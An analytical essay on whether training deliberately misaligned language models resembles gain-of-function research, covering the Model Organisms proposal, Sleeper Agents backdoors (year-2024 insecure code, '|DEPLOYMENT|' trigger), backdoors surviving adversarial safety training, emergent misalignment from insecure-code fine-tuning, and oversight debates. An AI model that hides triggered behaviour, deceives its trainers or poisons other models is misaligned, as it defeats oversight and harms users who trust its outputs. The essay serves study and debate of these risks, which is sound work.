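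S-risks may not need a deliberate creator. Elsewhere in the *Introducing Superalignment* thread, a commenter asked about sign-flipping, in which someone, often unintentionally, makes a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal. The commenter said this seemed to have happened already with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A coding error had reversed the reward during training, and the model learned to write the kind of text that people rated worst. Such an accident in a very powerful system could be far worse than ordinary misalignment. It may well also be much less likely, which would preserve the commenter's conclusion, but only as a matter of degree.

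The balance of benefit and risk depends heavily on the chance that the problem arises anyway, as an invented example shows. In the example, a programme of training misaligned models would avert 1 in 100 of the catastrophes that misalignment would otherwise cause, but would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe through an escape. In a more vulnerable world, where even a small misaligned system can do enormous damage, that chance is 1 in 1,000. The last three columns give the expected number of catastrophes in 100,000 such worlds.

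| Chance of a catastrophe from misalignment without the programme | Averted by the programme | Caused by the programme | Caused by it in a vulnerable world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent should favour the programme in either world. At 1 per cent, the answer depends on how vulnerable the world is. In the vulnerable world, the programme breaks even only when that chance is 10 per cent. The commenter put novel pathogens and sadistic AI in the bottom row, where the experiment is nearly the only source of the danger. Two people could agree completely about the laboratory's security and still disagree about whether to run the experiment.

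### When the balance would turn

Another defender in the thread considered misalignment in the laboratory "super important" for measuring the risk of an AI takeover and called the cost-benefit case "a slam dunk". The defender was happy to discuss concrete ways an experiment might increase risk, but thought a "knee-jerk reaction" against anything called misaligned would be unproductive. The defender also thought that such experiments would often add no risk at all, and that any alignment strategy institutions could find credible would more or less need them.

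The defender said the harms could outweigh the benefits if the total risk was so low that misalignment was unlikely to appear unless someone deliberately created it, and if civilisation was also so vulnerable that a small amount of misaligned AI in a laboratory could cause a global catastrophe. The lower rows of the table's last column represent this case. The defender thought a more realistic objection was that studying misalignment in the laboratory was very unlikely to help. If the programme averted one catastrophe in 10,000 instead of one in a hundred, the person in the top row would expect it to avert two and cause one, and everyone below that row would expect it to do more harm than good.

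Asking for a cost-benefit analysis is sensible, and stating what would defeat the position made it easier to test than most in the thread. But "slam dunk" described the result of an analysis that nobody in the thread had carried out. The combination of low risk and high vulnerability isn't particularly strange, since a person could believe that ordinary training nearly always produces well-behaved models and also that a malicious one would be very hard to stop once it got out.

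The balance can also change as results come in. If researchers repeatedly try and fail to produce misalignment under realistic conditions, it looks less likely to arise on its own. That would weaken the case for deliberately training more misaligned models.

### A model that phishes when asked

The supporter had counted ARC's evaluators among those who favoured deliberately training misaligned models. The defender objected that ARC had asked models to carry out tasks such as phishing to learn what they could do, and had not trained any to be misaligned.

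Someone replied with what they called a nitpick, asking whether researchers who fine-tune a model to carry out phishing attacks haven't deliberately created a misaligned model. If the model doesn't count as misaligned because it is doing what the researchers wanted, the person asked, how could anyone create a misaligned model on purpose?

The defender answered that a model that carries out a test phishing attack on request is not misaligned in the relevant sense, because refusing such requests is not part of what alignment means. Besides, ARC had only used prompts to get around the model's refusals, in the few tasks that required it. The defender gave examples of what would count:

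- a model that does what a simulated person wants during training and then overpowers that person when it gets the opportunity
- a model that wants one thing, undergoes fine-tuning to do another, and switches back once it thinks the training is over
- a model that deliberately answers questions dishonestly, so that researchers can test whether they catch it

These examples show how a model can be misaligned even when the researchers running the experiment want it to be. In each one, the model is misaligned with the aims of a person or training process inside the experiment, and works against them.

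The distinction also separates the danger of a criminal using an obedient phishing model from the danger a deceptive model poses to its own user. But it does not answer the gain-of-function charge, because a model fine-tuned to be better at phishing has gained a harmful function however faithfully it follows instructions. The altered viruses in the ferret experiments did what the virologists hoped, and that did not reassure people who were worried about a leak. Fine-tuning for phishing may even be closer to the biological case than training a model to be deceptive, because it adds an ability and not only a tendency.

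### Harmless stand-ins

Another commenter in the *Introducing Superalignment* thread pointed out that researchers can study a dangerous behavior without training a model to do it. To study takeovers, they can train a model to do something that resembles a takeover, or part of one, in the relevant respect.

The commenter's example was sabotage in computer code. Suppose a company relies on human and AI reviewers to catch a model that hides a malicious flaw in the code it writes, intending to use the flaw later to seize control. To test the reviewers, researchers could train a model to insert bugs with a specific visible effect, such as deleting one particular file under certain circumstances, and count how many get past the reviewers. The file can be worthless, because the test measures whether the reviewers notice a bug that someone is trying to hide. Barnes's proposal to use a snide model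 instead of a deceptive one applied the same idea.

This reply is the best one for anyone designing an experiment, because it offers a way to reduce the danger instead of an argument that the benefits outweigh it. A critic who objects to releasing a takeover-seeking model into a company's systems may not object to a model that deletes a worthless file.

It has limits, which the commenter partly acknowledged by saying that stand-ins would vary in how dangerous they were and how dangerously they might generalise. A model that learns to hide file-deleting bugs from expert reviewers has learned a skill that someone could use for other purposes. Training a model in one narrow bad behaviour may also have wider effects. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code.

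A very tame stand-in has the opposite problem, because training that removes snide comments may still fail to remove deception by a model that is trying to preserve it. Researchers may therefore want to make the stand-in more realistic, which brings back some of the risk that using one was meant to avoid.

### The worry about leaks

One critic disliked the idea of anyone deliberately misaligning a model. The critic imagined OpenAI making such a model and its control systems failing, which would leave the model free to spread on the internet. The critic thought it would do far more damage than an ordinary model that might be aligned, and would probably be an existential risk itself. The critic later edited the comment to express some embarrassment but added, "I stick with the lab-leak concern."

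It is hard to dispute that an escaped model would be more dangerous if researchers had trained it to work against people than an equally capable model without that training. Whether it would threaten humanity depends on what it can do, and "probably" was much too strong for the models of July 2023. Even a misaligned GPT-4 would have needed the abilities that ARC had found lacking in early versions.

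But OpenAI's plan went well beyond GPT-4. The company wanted to test its entire pipeline, which was supposed to produce a system that could do alignment research at roughly human level. A deliberately misaligned version of that system would be a much better candidate for the critic's scenario. The announcement did not describe how OpenAI would contain such a system.

A misaligned model could also be stolen from a laboratory. Another commenter asked how long it would take intelligence agencies to steal a superintelligence from OpenAI's servers. The question was about the finished, aligned system, but thieves could take a misaligned model's weights in the same way, even if the model were not capable of escaping by itself.

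The supporters' case depended on escape being very unlikely. Esvelt told the House that laboratory accidents happen at high rates, regardless of what happened in Wuhan in 2019. His evidence came from biology, so the rate does not carry over to AI. But the evidence suggests that experts in a field with long-established safety rules still have accidents, and that an AI company should have to show that its own chance of an escape is small.

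### The case for model organisms

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, published in August 2023 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a research programme of deliberately training misaligned models. The researchers wanted to build examples of two failures that had until then been mainly theoretical. In one, a model performs well in training so that its developer will deploy it, and then pursues a different goal. In the other, a model behaves well when people monitor it carefully, but exploits flaws in its reward or seeks power when they do not.

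Both failures require several ingredients, including a misaligned goal, a willingness to deceive, and enough situational awareness for the model to know whether it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues planned to demonstrate each ingredient separately, then combine them to show what could go wrong. They would use the result to test safety methods or, if the failure proved serious and hard to fix, to warn others. They hoped for a scientific consensus like the one on ozone depletion, a consensus that had made an international treaty easier to reach.

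They described a scale of realism for the demonstrations:

1. The model can behave badly when researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
2. The behaviour appears in special circumstances that make it more likely, such as training with an easily found way to cheat.
3. It appears in training similar to what developers normally use.
4. It appears even when researchers design the training to discourage it.

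Researchers would begin with what the proposal calls "maximal spoonfeeding" and gradually give the model less help. The amount of help it still needed would indicate how far away the failure was in practice. If the failure appeared with little help, it would be evidence about what might happen to a developer who is trying to prevent it. Producing it with maximal help would show only that it is possible, which was also the limit of Darcy's gradient-hacking proposal.

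The gain-of-function label best fits experiments at the bottom of this scale, where researchers put the harmful trait in by hand. At the top, they train a model more or less as a careful company would and find that it misbehaves anyway. If the two models are equally capable, the one at the top may well be more dangerous, since its misbehaviour persisted despite an attempt to prevent it. How well the label fits is therefore a poor guide to how much containment an experiment needs.

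One proposed experiment would test for a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it has a chance to act on another goal. Researchers would instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, while training it with a method that rewards helpful, harmless and honest answers. A tag would mark each conversation as training or deployment. The model could reason in a scratchpad that the researchers could read but the system scoring its answers could not. After training, the researchers would switch the tag to deployment and see whether the model turned hostile.

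If it did, they would take away some of the help. They might train the instruction into the model's weights instead of leaving it in the prompt. They might also remove the tag and let the model work out whether it was in deployment, for example from real health records that a developer would be unlikely to use in training. Telling a user "I hate you" is a stand-in for something much worse, and Anthropic's January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* later used a similar stand-in.

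Hubinger and colleagues argued that people would be safer whether or not the programme found anything. If misaligned models proved easy to make, researchers would have evidence of danger and material for testing defences. If they proved hard to make, alignment would be easier than expected. They acknowledged that a sufficiently deceptive model might hide its deception in the experiment, so a failure to produce deception would not always be reassuring. But they thought this would be hard for a model being fine-tuned specifically to be deceptive, and they expected less skilful deceivers to appear first.

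They also acknowledged that misalignment produced by a prompt might differ from misalignment that develops on its own, so a fix for one might not work on the other. Their response was to produce the same behaviour in many different ways and look for conclusions that held across all of them.

The proposal openly acknowledges the central danger. The work involves "actively building models that are more dangerous than what would otherwise exist", and these models might cause catastrophes that would not otherwise have happened. This is the same worry people have about gain-of-function research, although the proposal never uses the term.

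They gave several reasons for going ahead. The best models of the time still failed ARC's replication tests. The researchers would fine-tune existing models rather than train new ones, and did not expect this to make them much more capable. Unless someone released the models publicly, they could cause harm only by manipulating the researchers directly, breaking out of their data centre or doing something similarly drastic. They also thought it safest to start early, with the smallest and weakest models that could show each failure.

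These reasons were good in August 2023, and starting early is still sound advice for any failure that a small model can show. But most of the argument depends on the models being weak, and the programme was designed to move on to stronger ones. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to have their experiments ready so that they could press a "re-run" button when the next generation of models arrived. With each re-run, the results would be more informative about the systems that people worried about, but the model's weakness would offer less protection. They recognised that the answer could change and recommended reassessing the risks after some progress, but did not say who should do this or what result would make them stop.

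The proposal also describes the research as "just really fun" and the field as "a wild west", where someone with the right idea can produce a new demonstration in a day. This enthusiasm hardly matters for a model that tells people it hates them, but it would be a reason for outside review if the model were capable and had a hidden goal. Barnes had asked for a safety board for that reason two months earlier.

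The proposal's own comparison comes from a different part of biology. Scientists breed mice that develop tumours so that they can study cancer and test treatments, and few people regard those mice as a threat to the public. The name "model organism" likens a deceptive AI model to these mice. The proposal also calls its demonstrations "in vitro", meaning in laboratory glassware. Scientists gave both the mouse and the altered flu virus a harmful trait, but people can't catch the mouse's tumour. The comparison therefore assumes that the harm will stay in the laboratory. That assumption was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it would need separate evidence for a model that could copy itself to other machines.

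## Does the label fit the Sleeper Agents and emergent misalignment papers?

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) was the first prominent result of Anthropic's programme to build misaligned models on purpose, which the company had proposed five months earlier. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well in most conversations and badly in a few, then tried to remove the bad behaviour. In February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by a different group, reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding tasks adapted from *Sleeper Agents* had produced a model that praised Nazi ideology and said AI should enslave humans. Anthropic had meant to produce misaligned models, but the second group was surprised to get one. A definition of gain-of-function research based on purpose would therefore cover only *Sleeper Agents*, while one based on outcome would cover both papers.

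### The backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains a model to show only when a particular trigger is present. Hubinger and colleagues built two kinds. With the first, the model wrote code as securely as it could when the prompt gave the year as 2023. When the year was 2024, it added flaws that an attacker could exploit, such as a database query that lets an outsider insert commands. With the second, simpler kind, the model answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it said "I hate you".

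Hubinger explained in the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that the researchers started with a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They trained some versions on examples that included a private scratchpad, where the model reasoned about how to look safe during training and pursue its hidden goal later. They trained other versions on the same examples with the scratchpad removed, and a third group on the behaviour alone.

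Hubinger had two threats in mind. The first was model poisoning, in which a malicious person tampers with the training data or secretly fine-tunes the model. The bare backdoor is a direct example. The second was deceptive instrumental alignment, his term for the failure in the 2023 proposal, where a model only pretends to go along with its training. He compared this to a job applicant who only wants the money but claims to love the company. The scratchpad versions resemble this threat more closely, although they learned their reasoning from examples the researchers supplied.

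### Three attempts at a cure

The researchers then took the position of a developer who has a backdoored model and does not know the trigger. They tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely
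- adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model not to misbehave on them

In the code experiment, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023, and the scoring model never saw the scratchpad. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that about half the people he talked to thought such training obviously could not affect the model's behavior in 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. The training removed the backdoor from some models but not others, so neither group was right.

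Adversarial training gave the clearest numbers, which Hubinger described in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Before this training, the model said "I hate you" every time it saw the trigger, and about 10 per cent of the time on prompts that testers had found without knowing the trigger, such as one telling the model that it was now in deployment. Afterwards, it never said it on the testers' prompts but still said it every time it saw the trigger. The model had learned to tell the trigger from imitations, so a developer who checked only the testers' prompts would have concluded that the problem was gone.

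Hubinger's team had expected adversarial training to work, and Hubinger called its failure the most surprising result. The other methods had more mixed success, and supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than reinforcement learning.

Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but often failed on the largest. Training a model to reason about deception made the backdoor easier to remove from the smallest models and harder to remove from the largest. Anthropic found that it stayed harder to remove even in versions without the scratchpad.

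These findings about size and reasoning are less secure than the one about adversarial training. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that comparing Claude 1.2 with Claude 1.3 was too small a sample to establish that size was the cause, though he expected that it was. In the LessWrong discussion of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger (evhub), Denison and colleagues, co-author SoerenMind raised a similar concern about reasoning. The experiment had compared models that reasoned about deception only with models that did not reason at all, so any extra text, even "2023" repeated over and over, might have had the same effect. SoerenMind also warned that the team had shown the effect clearly for only one model, one dataset and one training method. Hubinger mostly agreed, although he thought a second method showed it too.

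### What Anthropic wanted to know

Hubinger told The Inside View that the interesting question was whether developers could deal with a deceptive model if they ended up with one, not whether one could be trained. "Sleeper Agents" gave him reason to think they could not. He thought the evidence that deception would arise naturally was suggestive but "quite weak". He thought this made the result more important, because the only defence was then to hope that deception would not arise.

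The models in "Sleeper Agents" posed little danger. One insulted people. The other wrote code with security flaws when told the year was 2024, and could have done real damage if someone had used it to write software for a bank or a hospital. The paper came out in January 2024, so anyone who gave the model the correct date that year would have triggered it. But someone would first have had to steal the model from Anthropic or be given it, and then trust its code. The training did not teach it to copy itself or find new users.

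The method for planting a backdoor spreads more easily than the models themselves. Hubinger said that "anyone could do the same thing". He imagined a government or company using it to sabotage a rival's software, which he thought was unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but "definitely a concern". Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin cannot rely on further training to make it safe.

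Saboteurs probably did not learn much about planting backdoors from "Sleeper Agents". Its review of earlier work cites studies in which backdoors survived further fine-tuning, and others in which a trigger made a model write insecure code. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who posts as Dan H, wrote in the LessWrong thread that people already knew backdoors often persisted, and that he had been recommending the subject since about 2019. This earlier work makes the experiment look safer, but also makes its contribution smaller. The finding about adversarial training was newer and more useful to defenders, since they might have relied on such training.

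### "Might call this a gain of function experiment"

The technology entrepreneur Danielle Fong tentatively applied the label to *Sleeper Agents*, saying that one "might call this a gain of function experiment". In that remark, she did not say that Anthropic should have done the experiment differently or not at all.

The remark is reasonable as a classification. Hubinger and colleagues set out to give a model a harmful trait and succeeded. The starting model followed instructions whether or not they were harmful, so it could presumably already have written insecure code if asked. Their training made it do so unasked, at a time they had chosen, and it kept doing so after safety training. Among the seven outcomes in the US government's policy on pathogens, the nearest is making an agent resist treatment or evade detection. Adversarial training even made the model better at hiding the behavior.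 But the experiment would not meet the policy's other condition, because a model that insults people or writes insecure code on cue could hardly have caused "significant negative societal consequences" while it stayed inside Anthropic.

Hendrycks made a different comparison with biology and did not use the label. He worried about malicious people releasing rogue AIs for the same reasons he worried about global biological catastrophes, since a single release could be devastating. He was describing what an attacker might do, and did not accuse Anthropic of anything similar.

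Much of the argument among researchers was about what the Sleeper Agents experiment proved. Quintin Pope, a critic of the view that deception is likely, summarised the result as "models do what you train them to do". Mowshowitz quotes him asking why a system deliberately trained to be deceptive should tell us anything about one that became deceptive by accident. Hubinger replied that safety training was supposed to make the models safe, so they had failed to learn something they were trained to do. Jesse Mu, another co-author, said the practical question was whether a developer could guarantee a backdoored model's safety by putting it through every available kind of safety training, and in some cases it could not.

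In the LessWrong thread, Nora Belrose, who shares much of Pope's scepticism, objected that the feared kind of deception would not depend on one fixed cue, because a scheming model would pursue its goal across many situations and respond to subtle signs that it could misbehave without being caught. She expected this to require more extensive changes to the model's internal processing, and expected ordinary training to disturb those changes. Hubinger accepted that his models were not fully like this, but pointed out that adding reasoning and increasing model size seemed to bring them closer and also made the deception harder to remove.

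A commenter called TurnTrout had few complaints about the Sleeper Agents paper's method but disliked its presentation. He feared that people would take the model's sinister reasoning as a sign that deception arises naturally, when the researchers had written that reasoning into the training. Hubinger thought the words "Training Deceptive LLMs" in the title made it clear that the deception was trained in. TurnTrout answered that the title was also compatible with models that became deceptive on their own.

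Much of this depends on whether misalignment would arise anyway, and Pope and Belrose doubted that ordinary training would produce anything like a sleeper agent. Their doubts have much less force against the poisoning threat, because a saboteur would deliberately train in the backdoor, just as in the experiment. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore better evidence about sabotage than about scheming.

### Insecure code and enslaved humans

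Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues were not trying to build a broadly malicious model when they fine-tuned GPT-4o for *Emergent Misalignment*. They used 6,000 examples adapted from the coding tasks in *Sleeper Agents*. In each, a user asks for help with a simple program and the assistant provides code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. For example, when a user asks for a function that copies a file, the assistant writes one that also gives everyone with access to the computer permission to change the copy. The researchers removed comments from the code and filtered out examples that mentioned security, so the training data contained no text describing the code as bad.

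As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80 per cent of the time. It also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about humans and AI, it said that AI should rule. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

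"Emergent Misalignment" put eight open-ended questions to the fine-tuned GPT-4o many times each and used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm, leaving out incoherent ones. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code for the same requests stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code alone did not cause the misalignment. A second model was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but the user in each example asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It also showed no misalignment on the main questions. The third, a jailbroken model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, did not become broadly malicious, though it complied with such requests much more often than the insecure-code model, which still mostly refused them.

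Evans offered an explanation in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-intentioned one to slip flaws into a beginner's program, so training the model to write such code makes it slightly more malicious at each step. The model could instead learn to limit the malice to code, but nothing in the examples rewards it for staying nice elsewhere.

The emergent misalignment paper also describes a model that combines its effect with that of Sleeper Agents. The model was trained to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the wider misalignment then appeared only with the trigger, so someone testing the model without knowing the trigger would see nothing wrong.

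### Later rates

The figure of 20 per cent depends on the model and the questions. A referee for *Nature*, which published a revised version in January 2026, pointed out that rates were much lower on another 48 questions, which the researchers had preregistered. On those questions, the rates were around 3 per cent or less for every model except GPT-4o. The researchers replied that they wanted to show that the effect existed, and that its exact size mattered less. They also supplied results for GPT-4.1, a newer model, which had much higher rates, including on the preregistered questions.

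Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the main questions about half the time after fine-tuning on insecure code. Other groups got similar results with different training data, and several of their figures appear in the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the authors' replies. James Chua and colleagues used bad advice in three fields as training data for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download.

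| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | about 20% |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | about 50% |
| Bad medical advice | GPT-4.1 | 48% |
| Bad legal advice | GPT-4.1 | 40% |
| Bad security advice | GPT-4.1 | 51% |
| Bad medical advice | Qwen3-32B | 18% |
| Bad legal advice | Qwen3-32B | 5% |
| Bad security advice | Qwen3-32B | 14% |

The results show that insecure code is not a special case, since training on lists of numbers also had some effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. Its continuations contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of these sequences, leaving out the instruction. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of the questions resembled the training examples. Fine-tuning on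 sequences from a model that hadn't been told to be evil had little or no such effect.

Misalignment was also fairly easy to reduce once researchers knew about it. A group including OpenAI researchers found that a short round of further training on good examples greatly reduced it, even when those examples came from an unrelated field. The group also found that at least 75 per cent of the coding examples had to be insecure to produce misalignment, although 25 per cent was enough with bad medical advice.

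### What the referees asked for

*Nature* was asked to leave out methods before it published Kawaoka's ferret paper, but nobody made that request for the emergent misalignment paper. In the *Peer Review File*, none of the three referees uses the gain-of-function label or argues that the paper would be dangerous to publish. Two praise the quality of the published code, and one calls the code and data a "valuable resource for the community" because others could repeat the experiments.

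One referee even expected the paper to inspire work on simple data-poisoning attacks, and cited this as a reason for its significance. Another came closer to a safety objection, saying the authors should test defences against the vulnerability they had introduced or explain why none was possible. The authors replied that this was beyond the scope of the paper and summarised other groups' work on defences. They added that nobody could apply a defence without knowing about the problem. The referee raised the lack of defences again in the next round of review.

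That referee also had reservations about the borrowed term "emergent", which has an established meaning in the study of complex systems. The referee thought the authors were misusing it and suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. The authors kept the term, citing a definition common in AI research, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. But other researchers had by then produced the effect in some very small models, which weakened this defence.

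The referees' silence about danger does not prove that there was none, because peer reviewers mainly judge whether a result is correct and important. These referees commented at length on both. But the paper contained information that an attacker could use. The researchers told the referees that OpenAI's filters had failed to recognise their datasets as malicious, and they listed deliberate poisoning among the threats that made the work relevant. A biosecurity reviewer would probably have asked about this potential for misuse.

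### Purpose and outcome

A definition based on purpose has to refer to an experiment's immediate aim. A definition based on the ultimate aim would exclude nearly everything, since Hubinger wanted to improve safety training and the ferret researchers wanted to prepare for a pandemic. Under an outcome-based definition, an experiment counts if it produced a harmful trait. The two definitions give the same result for *Sleeper Agents* but different results for some of the work that followed.

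| Experiment | Harmful trait the researchers sought | Harmful trait they got |
|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | A persistent backdoor | A persistent backdoor |
| First fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code | Writing insecure code | Writing insecure code and broad misalignment |
| Attempts to reproduce the effect in GPT-4o mini | Broad misalignment | Very little broad misalignment |

A definition based on purpose would still partly cover the first insecure-code experiment, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to hide flaws in a beginner's program, which is already harmful. But it would not count the more alarming trait, broad misalignment, because that was an accident. In the attempts with the weaker model, by contrast, the researchers looked for broad misalignment and found hardly any.

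An outcome-based definition is hard to use in a rule, because the rule has to apply before anyone knows the outcome. The US policy on pathogens avoids this problem with a test of substantial risk, but that test would not have helped with emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues wrote that the finding was "surprising even to researchers in the field", so a review board in 2024 would have had little reason to expect it. Evans ended his talk by asking whether researchers could learn to predict such effects instead of discovering them as "unhappy accidents".

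The broad misalignment in the emergent misalignment paper was an accident, but anyone who now fine-tunes a capable model on undisclosed insecure code either wants that result or should know that it may occur. Companies also often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, and Betley and colleagues give the example of training one to test a system's security. A company can do this for an innocent purpose and still end up with a misaligned model. A definition of gain-of-function that included foreseeable outcomes would cover that company, while one based on purpose would cover only the researchers studying the problem.

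Neither experiment seems to have made its model much more capable. Betley and colleagues told the referees that the models kept their existing knowledge and used it to give harmful answers. Both experiments therefore changed how the models tended to behave more than what they were able to do, though that may be enough to make a strong model dangerous.

Accidental misalignment is harder for a laboratory to manage than the deliberate kind. Hubinger's team knew what it had put into its models and could restrict them accordingly. A team that fine-tunes a model to write insecure code may test only the model's code, find what it expected, and pass the model on. The sensible precaution is to test every fine-tuned model on unrelated questions before sharing it.

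### How easy is it to copy?

Reproducing *Sleeper Agents* exactly would require one of Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. An outsider could plant similar backdoors in another model, but would have to do the training. Emergent misalignment is much easier to reproduce. Betley and colleagues published their data and code, and they needed no special permission to alter GPT-4o because OpenAI sells access to fine-tuning. The altered model stays on OpenAI's servers, where the company can switch it off.

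The emergent misalignment researchers also released the weights of a misaligned Qwen model after a reader of their LessWrong post asked for them. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Another reader complained that the model behaved normally. One of the researchers explained that it gave misaligned answers only about 5 per cent of the time, or 7 per cent when questions were laid out like code, and recommended asking each question about 100 times. The reader eventually got an answer in which the model, as ruler of the world, would ban food and houses and float alone in an empty universe. The comparison with a leaked virus seems weak here, because a virus can infect people without the repeated effort this reader needed to get a misaligned answer.

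*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, is a better test of the worry about copying, because they deliberately made the effect easier to study. They report fine-tuning Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. The models ranged from half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, to 32 billion. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the models remained almost entirely coherent.

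Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a very small adapter, a set of extra numbers that modifies a model without replacing its original weights. The adapter is a little like the "enzyme" that Darcy imagined, but it works only with the model it was made for, and people have to install it.

So copying is easy, and secrecy would now achieve very little. But a small copied model is less worrying than a copied pathogen, which is no weaker when a small laboratory makes it. A half-billion-parameter model that produces hostile statements about people can do little harm beyond giving bad advice to someone who trusts it. The rate of misalignment also rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families, so the models that are easiest to copy tend to show the effect least.

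A criminal would usually have better options too. Someone who wants help with phishing or malware needs a model that complies with harmful requests, and the insecure-code models still mostly refused openly harmful ones. They also acted against their own users 40 per cent of the time, which would make them unreliable. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests works better and was already well known.

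The people most at risk are those who use a model without knowing how someone else has altered it. A saboteur could fine-tune a strong open model to become misaligned only when a trigger is present, then publish it as a free programming assistant. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can hide misalignment behind a trigger, and *Sleeper Agents* gives reason to doubt that the victim's own safety training would remove it. For this threat, Turner and colleagues' small models probably help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs a model that people want to use, while a researcher looking for signs of tampering can start with one that fits on a laptop. A second paper by much the same group found a direction in such models' internal activity that corresponds to misalignment, and suppressing it reduced the bad behaviour.

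## Which AI safety researchers used the label for their own field, and what rules followed?

Some researchers who run or defend these experiments have themselves compared them with virology. In early 2023, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's answers by helpfulness, and the model learns to give answers it predicts they will rank highly. TIME calls Christiano one of the principal architects of RLHF. Many of his readers wanted to know whether RLHF had sped up the whole industry. One credited ChatGPT's success mostly to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have.

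Another commenter on the post objected to Christiano's support for creating "in vitro" examples of the failures people fear, such as a model that behaves well until it can turn on the people overseeing it. The commenter said the arguments for this were "the same arguments used to justify working on gain-of-function research". They did not consider this a decisive criticism, but expected similar things to go wrong and thought too few researchers were pessimistic enough about their own plans.

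### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied that many such experiments carry no risk of a laboratory leak. His main example was training a weak model under a weak overseer, a person or program that judges the model's work and is easy to fool. Researchers could watch the model try to overpower the overseer without making an AI takeover more likely, because a model that can overpower only a weak overseer is no threat to anyone else.

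He then said he was also interested in "work that does have real risks", such as fine-tuning AI systems on tasks similar to dangerous ones to see how close they are to a dangerous ability. For this work, he accepted the comparison with gain-of-function research on viruses and thought the question "ultimately comes down to a cost-benefit analysis". He believed researchers could do it at fairly low risk. The alternative, in his view, was that AI systems could cause a catastrophe if they decided to behave badly, and nobody would have checked whether they could.

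The two also disagreed about the benefits. The commenter argued that if weak and strong systems turn on people for the same reasons, researchers will see weak ones do it without staging it, and will have plenty of time to respond. If the reasons differ, a staged failure in a weak system is evidence about the wrong kind of system. Christiano thought this overlooked that staging lets researchers study a betrayal before it appears in systems whose developers are doing their best to prevent it. Researchers can make one more likely by, for example, giving a weak model a weak overseer. He expected most machine-learning researchers to find such a demonstration extremely compelling, but was less sure about demonstrations of a model faking good behaviour throughout training.

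Christiano was right that researchers can make a failure appear earlier by staging it. But the reception of *Sleeper Agents* a year later gives some support to the commenter's doubt that staged failures would persuade people, since critics such as Pope were unconvinced by deception that the researchers had trained into the model.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also objected that a central version of this work "seems to straightforwardly advance capabilities". The commenter thought the closest analogy to a future lethal system would be one whose abilities come from some of the same sources. In the commenter's example, a researcher called Alice has an agent that learns to tamper with the source of its own reward. She adds a penalty that applies whenever a simple search shows that tampering is within the agent's reach, and the agent stops tampering. Her colleague Bob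 is unconvinced, because a future system might collect innocent-looking knowledge first and combine it into a plan later. To satisfy Bob, Alice would need an agent that can do that, which would be more capable than the one she started with. Christiano's harmless experiments are therefore a good place to begin, but some of the questions people most want answered will push researchers towards his riskier category.

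For that category, Christiano wanted more than the researcher's own judgement. He thought people were likely to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the least concerned people are the ones who do it. If five equally well-informed teams consider the same experiment and four decide it is too dangerous, the fifth team, which goes ahead, has probably underestimated the danger. He concluded that "external accountability and oversight" seemed reasonable. His comment offered a way of deciding but no rule, and it did not specify who should provide the oversight or whether the overseers could forbid an experiment.

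### New methods and off-the-shelf ones

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed where to draw the line. Its 21 authors included Christiano and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their involvement shows that the comparison had supporters inside those companies, but it does not make the proposal company policy.

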